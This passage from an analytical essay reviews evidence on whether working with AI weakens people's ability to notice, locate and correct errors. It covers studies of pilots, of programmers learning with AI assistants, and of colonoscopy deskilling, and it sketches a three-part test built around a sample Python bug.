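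The paper's abstract lists recognizing instrument failures among the tasks that gave pilots trouble, but the detailed results divide recognition into several steps. Casner and colleagues secretly turned off the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults. They made the pilot's altimeter and heading indicator wrong while the cockpit's other altimeters and heading indicators stayed right, and later made every airspeed reading wrong. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots succeeded at each step.

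| Fault | Said something was wrong | Diagnosed the problem | Avoided the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 13 | 4 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Airspeed | 16 | 15 | 1 |

The consequences were straying from the assigned altitude, straying from the assigned heading, and flying slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Across the three faults, pilots said something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, diagnosed the problem in 37, and avoided the consequence in 15. They almost always noticed the fault, so "recognizing failures" is a misleading name for what they found difficult.

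The altimeter fault resembles a contradiction in a text, because the pilot's altimeter disagreed with others in the same cockpit. Checking the other altimeters helped but wasn't enough. All five pilots who didn't visibly check them strayed from their altitude, and so did 7 of the 11 who did.

These results fit the prediction that people keep noticing errors after becoming worse at dealing with them, but they are weak evidence for it. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no comparison group, so the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing such faults. The noticing score may also be too high, because it would include any pilots who spoke up only after an alarm sounded. Pilots who know researchers are watching them in a simulator are also probably more alert than pilots on an ordinary night flight.

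Other results from the study support the idea that deskilling could weaken noticing. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time when the autopilot was flying, compared with about 7 percent when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors and set off the stall warning more often. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually let their minds wander while the automation flies may lose more of their skill. But easily distracted pilots would do worse in such a test even if they had lost no skill.

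Lack of practice doesn't affect every skill equally. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their memory for procedures, mental calculation and recognition of abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Checking AI output depends almost entirely on cognitive skills like these, so there is reason to expect some decline in people who stop using them. But the study gives no reason to expect correction to decline more than noticing, since both require thought.

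### Predictions by type of error

Evidence from ageing, proofreading and aviation supports different predictions for different errors, because people need different things to notice them. The last column of the table is an informed guess, since no study has tested these predictions together.

| Type of error | What noticing takes | What correction takes | Most likely decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled word | Recognizing that a familiar word looks wrong | Recalling the spelling | Correction, but only slightly |
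| Contradiction within the output | Comparing two places | Finding out which one is right | Noticing if people skim, correction if they lose knowledge |
| False statement that contradicts nothing else | Knowing roughly what is true | Knowing exactly what is true | Both, and noticing further if people also skim |
| Omission | Knowing what should be there | Knowing what should be there | Both by about the same amount |
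| Visible failure, such as a program that crashes | Almost nothing | Tracing the cause and repairing it | Localization and correction |

A test that used only one of these types of error could support either prediction, depending on the type. If every planted error makes a program crash, people can hardly get worse at noticing errors, so any loss of skill will show up in locating or correcting them. If every error is a contradiction between two figures on distant pages, a mark on the wrong figure also shows which one to change, so correction will be easy and noticing will seem the main problem.

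The clinic passage falls between two of the types because its 90 percent conflicts with the other figures, but only a reader who knows how to combine those figures can see the conflict. A reader who has forgotten how may retain only a vague sense that 90 percent is too high, which graded answers could detect.

Localization is the hardest step to predict, because the studies of proofreading and ageing mostly treat it as part of detection. Someone who notices a wrong number has usually also located the error. In a program or a long argument, though, the symptom may be far from the cause, and tracing it requires the step-by-step understanding that people stop using when an AI does the tracing. In those cases, localization should decline along with correction. The X-ray experiments also suggest this, since the scientist could recognize a strange chart while the agents searched the code.

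### Predictions by type of work

In some jobs, people judge the AI's output and send it back for repair. The scientist in the X-ray experiments worked like this, and so do programmers who tell a coding agent that something is broken and let it find the cause. They see errors often enough to stay good at noticing them, but have little reason to correct any themselves. Their ability to correct errors should therefore decline first, provided they had it before.

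In other jobs, the AI is almost always right and the person's task is to approve its work. Unprompted noticing should decline first in these jobs, perhaps within weeks, as people learn that close reading rarely finds errors. Correction should decline later, if at all, as people forget how to do work they no longer do. Eventually this forgetting should also reduce prompted noticing, at least for errors that people need subject knowledge to see. A study that tests people after one month and again after a year could find noticing weaker at the first test and correction weaker at the second, so the timing of the tests can determine which prediction seems right.

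Neither noticing nor correction should decline much when people still do a large part of the work themselves. Crowston and Bolici describe medical coders, who assign standard codes to patient records. The AI suggested codes, and the coders had to reject the wrong ones and could add any it had missed. The coders were practising both steps, and Crowston and Bolici classify this use of AI as maintaining skill. The system could instead erode their skill if it became so accurate that they rarely rejected a suggestion.

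Beginners have no earlier skill to lose, so for them the question is which step they fail to learn. Someone who has always had AI write the first draft may never have worked through the task from start to finish. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), for example, programmers who learned a new code library with AI help ran into fewer errors than those who learned it without AI. Fewer errors speed up the work but give beginners less practice in recognizing and fixing them. If Hacker et al.'s rule applies to beginners, those who never learn to produce the right answer will also be poor at noticing wrong ones, however many AI outputs they review.

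Experts know their subject more thoroughly than beginners, so a year of disuse may be less likely to leave them unable to correct an ordinary error. But they can still become complacent, as Parasuraman and Manzey found. Studies of experienced staff should therefore be more likely to find a decline only in noticing errors, while studies of trainees should be more likely to find weakness in both noticing and correcting them.

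## What studies of AI use and skill have scored so far

No published study seems to have scored even two of the three steps (noticing, locating and correcting errors) separately in the same people before and after a period of AI use. Dong and colleagues, using teaching videos, and Beck and colleagues, using emissions tables, scored how people check AI output. But they tested people only once, so their results can't show whether AI use had changed anyone's skill. The studies that did look for such a change mostly scored something other than how people handle AI errors, so working out what they imply about the three steps takes some care.

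### Programmers who learned with AI

The most relevant experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. None of them had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, one of which had to print a line every second while other tasks ran. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could write the whole solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI.

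The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percent of the total, so the summary's gap of 17 percentage points may be slightly too high. The effect is large, at about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). The AI group finished the programs about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

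The quiz had conceptual questions, such as what happens to a task when another task it started fails; code-reading questions, such as when each task in a program starts and finishes; and debugging questions, including one about a program that set up its tasks incorrectly. The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. The paper shows these subscores only in a chart without printed values, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison. They also report no test of whether the gap was larger for debugging than for the other types. With 14 questions split among three types, the debugging score probably depends on about five questions.

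Shen and Tamkin define debugging as the ability to identify and diagnose errors. Identifying an error could mean noticing it or locating it, and diagnosing it means explaining why the program fails, so one score covers several abilities. A participant who ran out of time called the debugging questions the "bug-finding questions", which suggests that participants knew the programs contained bugs. If so, the quiz hardly tested noticing, and a low score means that a participant couldn't locate or explain an error. A score for noticing would also have required some programs without bugs, to measure false alarms.

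The quiz didn't test whether people could correct a faulty program, because the researchers left out questions that required writing code. They didn't want the scores to depend on syntax mistakes, which people can easily fix with AI or a web search. That makes sense in a test of understanding. The AI group may well have been worse at correcting programs too, since its median programmer ran into only one error while working, compared with three in the other group.

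The experiment measured failure to acquire a skill, which The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes from losing a skill already acquired. The experiment can't show what happens to programmers who knew Trio well and then let an AI write their code.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent on the quiz, about as much as the group without AI. Four others, who repeatedly had it debug or check their code, averaged 24 percent. This doesn't show whether people who leave debugging to an AI learn to debug, because the 24 percent is for the whole quiz and people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those four may have asked for so much help because they were already struggling.

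A blog post, *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, argues that the two groups weren't comparable. The programmers without AI seem to have had no code completion or other modern tools either, and the time limit put them under more stress. These differences are a good reason to ignore the result on speed. They explain the quiz scores less well, because worse tools and more stress should have hurt the group without AI, which scored higher. Still, poor tools may have caused some of the errors that this group learned from, in which case the difference in scores isn't due to AI alone. The post also objects that nobody was tested again later. Anthropic's summary likewise says that the study doesn't settle whether an immediate quiz predicts longer-term skill.

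### Recall and unaided performance

Another experiment did include a later test. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had computer science students write three short programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, and analysed the results of 55 of them. The ChatGPT group's programs scored 89 percent and the web search group's 69 percent. The students then answered ten open questions from memory, some about general programming concepts and some about details of the programs they had just submitted. The ChatGPT group scored 41 percent and the web search group 53 percent. Two days later, the scores were 39 and 52 percent.

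These scores measure recall, which is only loosely related to handling errors. A student who can't remember how her program handled an unusual input might still notice the mistake when reading the code. The students with ChatGPT considered only 45 percent of the submitted code their own, compared with 81 percent in the other group. Part of the gap in recall scores may therefore arise because people usually remember what they wrote better than what they only read.

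Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve puzzles before, during and after a period when some of them could use AI. Each puzzle involved putting six objects in order by following five rules. In the middle phase, two of the three groups could pay a few cents for an AI to reveal the position of one object, with one group charged less than the other. In the last phase, without AI, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group that had been offered the lower price took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had never had AI and 87 for the group offered the higher price. Every group improved over the session, so cheap help may have slowed learning, but it didn't reduce the skill people started with.

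The puzzles partly test error handling. After a first attempt, people learned how many of the six objects were in the right place, but not which ones. Anyone with a wrong answer therefore knew it contained an error and had to find and fix it. Success on the second attempt would have measured locating and correcting errors together, but the accuracy measure doesn't separate it from success on the first. The errors were also the participants' own, because the AI in this experiment was always right.

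Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI helps or harms unaided performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, AI use lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions. In a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, access to AI raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high school students, an ordinary AI tutor lowered later exam scores by 17 percent, while a version that gave hints caused no detectable loss.

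Even if these results agreed, they would be weak evidence about how well people correct errors. Someone who can solve a problem alone can usually replace a wrong answer to it with the right one, so a fall in unaided performance may mean that correction has worsened too. But correcting an answer often takes less skill than producing one. Dan could work out the clinic's 8 percent because the passage contained the figures he needed. If he had written it himself, he might not have known which figures to collect. A person could lose that planning skill and still correct most errors. A person might also solve problems as well as ever but have become worse at following someone else's reasoning, which checking AI output requires.

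Fan suggests recording monitoring, verification and correction as separate functions when tracking which parts of a task people do themselves while working with AI. If a later test also scored these functions separately, researchers could compare what people practised with what they can later do alone.

### Doctors who looked for polyps without AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its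 introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors were looking for growths in patients, not errors in AI output. Finding an adenoma is a little like noticing and locating an error, because the doctor has to see both that something is wrong and where. Nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctors missed, so the true hit rate is unknown. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because the measure ignores harmless tissue mistaken for an adenoma, so researchers can't calculate d′ or c. The doctors may have become worse at recognizing adenomas, looked less carefully, or become less willing to act on doubtful ones. Budzyń and colleagues suggest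 that reliance on AI made doctors less motivated, focused and responsible, which sounds more like complacency than forgetting.

Several critics doubt that AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned that other factors might have influenced the result. One possible factor is a change in the patients. They were slightly younger in the second period, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower in the second period.

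Workload is a more serious problem. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may inspect the bowel more quickly, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations even with the AI on, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Heavier workloads or different patients could have produced these results by lowering detection rates both with and without the AI, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

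A few doctors also account for much of the fall. The five female doctors' rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change that could be due to chance. The statistical model allowed for some doctors finding more adenomas than others, but apparently not for AI affecting some doctors more than others, so the result may look more certain than it is.

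*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarizes another objection, that two secondary measures didn't fall significantly. But neither result shows that the doctors' skill was intact. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell 20 percent, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is close to the 21 percent fall in the main measure. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06, but doctors found so few of them that the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half.

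In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but interpret it differently. They suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. Their skill at spotting polyps would then weaken while these other skills improved. A study that measures only how often doctors find adenomas can't confirm or rule out this explanation. In their reply to this and other letters, the study's researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and said new studies must determine whether the effect is genuine.

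A larger study has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The rate for the six experienced doctors was 28.3 percent before the AI period and 27.2 percent after. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, mainly because the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few of the later examinations. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, hardly any change remained.

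This is some reassurance, but it doesn't prove that the doctors kept their skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The study also had no comparison group that never used AI, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, especially among the less experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided performance was measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If it does, inattention explains it better than lost knowledge.

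Two more studies offer evidence against deskilling. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later examinations, but the study included only six doctors. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) defends a longer study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors kept up their detection rates without AI, but cautions that the existing studies differ too much for definite conclusions. None of this research scored what doctors do when the AI marks the wrong spot.

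### How to get three scores from the programming experiment

Researchers have scored some of these steps separately in programming, though not to study AI use. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 professional software engineers worked on 27 real bugs. For each bug, they had to point out the faulty statements, explain how the error came about and write a fix. They started with a bug report and a test that the program failed, so they didn't have to notice that anything was wrong.

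Shen and Tamkin's experiment would need only a different final test. Programmers would learn Trio with or without AI, as before, and then review short AI-written programs. The following program is supposed to count the seconds on the screen and print "Hello" after two seconds.

```
async def greet():
    trio.sleep(2)
    print("Hello")

async def main():
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
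        nursery.start_soon(greet)
        nursery.start_soon(count_seconds)
```

The second line should begin with "await", which makes the task wait until the pause is over. Without it, the program prints "Hello" immediately. A programmer might instead replace the line with `time.sleep(2)`, Python's ordinary command for a pause. "Hello" would then appear at the right time, but the counter would freeze for two seconds because this command stops every task. Under the rubric described earlier, this fix counts as a full repair with a new error.

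The researcher could prepare 24 faulty programs with one planted error each and eight correct ones, and divide the test into three parts.

| Part | Programs | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 faulty, 8 correct | Say whether the program does what it should, and how sure you are | Noticing (d′ and c) |
| 2 | 8 others, each with one error | Choose the faulty line | Localization |
| 3 | 8 others, with the faulty line marked | Rewrite the line | Correction |

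As with the marked and unmarked passages, the researcher should vary which faulty programs people get in which part. People shouldn't be able to run the programs in the first two parts, because Python displays a warning when "await" is missing. In part 3, the code editor can flag syntax errors before people submit their answers, which would deal with Shen and Tamkin's reason for leaving out code writing. An automated test can then check when "Hello" appears and whether the counter keeps running.

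Each program should have its own page, with no way to go back. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, people scrolled between questions and worked out answers from the code in other questions. In this test, a correct program that contains "await trio.sleep(2)" would reveal the error in a faulty one. The researcher could give an equivalent set of programs some weeks later to find out whether any difference lasts. Bergh and Vassar used the same questions both times, so their participants' second scores may partly reflect memory of the first test.

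The experiment would also need more people. With 26 in each group, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations in a single score. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 people in each group, and detecting a dissociation of that size would take about twice as many.

This design would still measure only what people fail to learn. To study lost skill, the researcher would have to recruit programmers who already know a library well, test them, randomly assign half to work without AI for several months, and test everyone again. Getting people to follow the rules would be hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, 35 and about 25 percent of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, even though the session was short. Screen recordings let the researchers check compliance in later sessions, but few people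 would agree to be recorded at work for months. To avoid post-treatment bias, the researcher should compare the groups as originally assigned, though this would probably understate the effect of AI if many people broke the rules.
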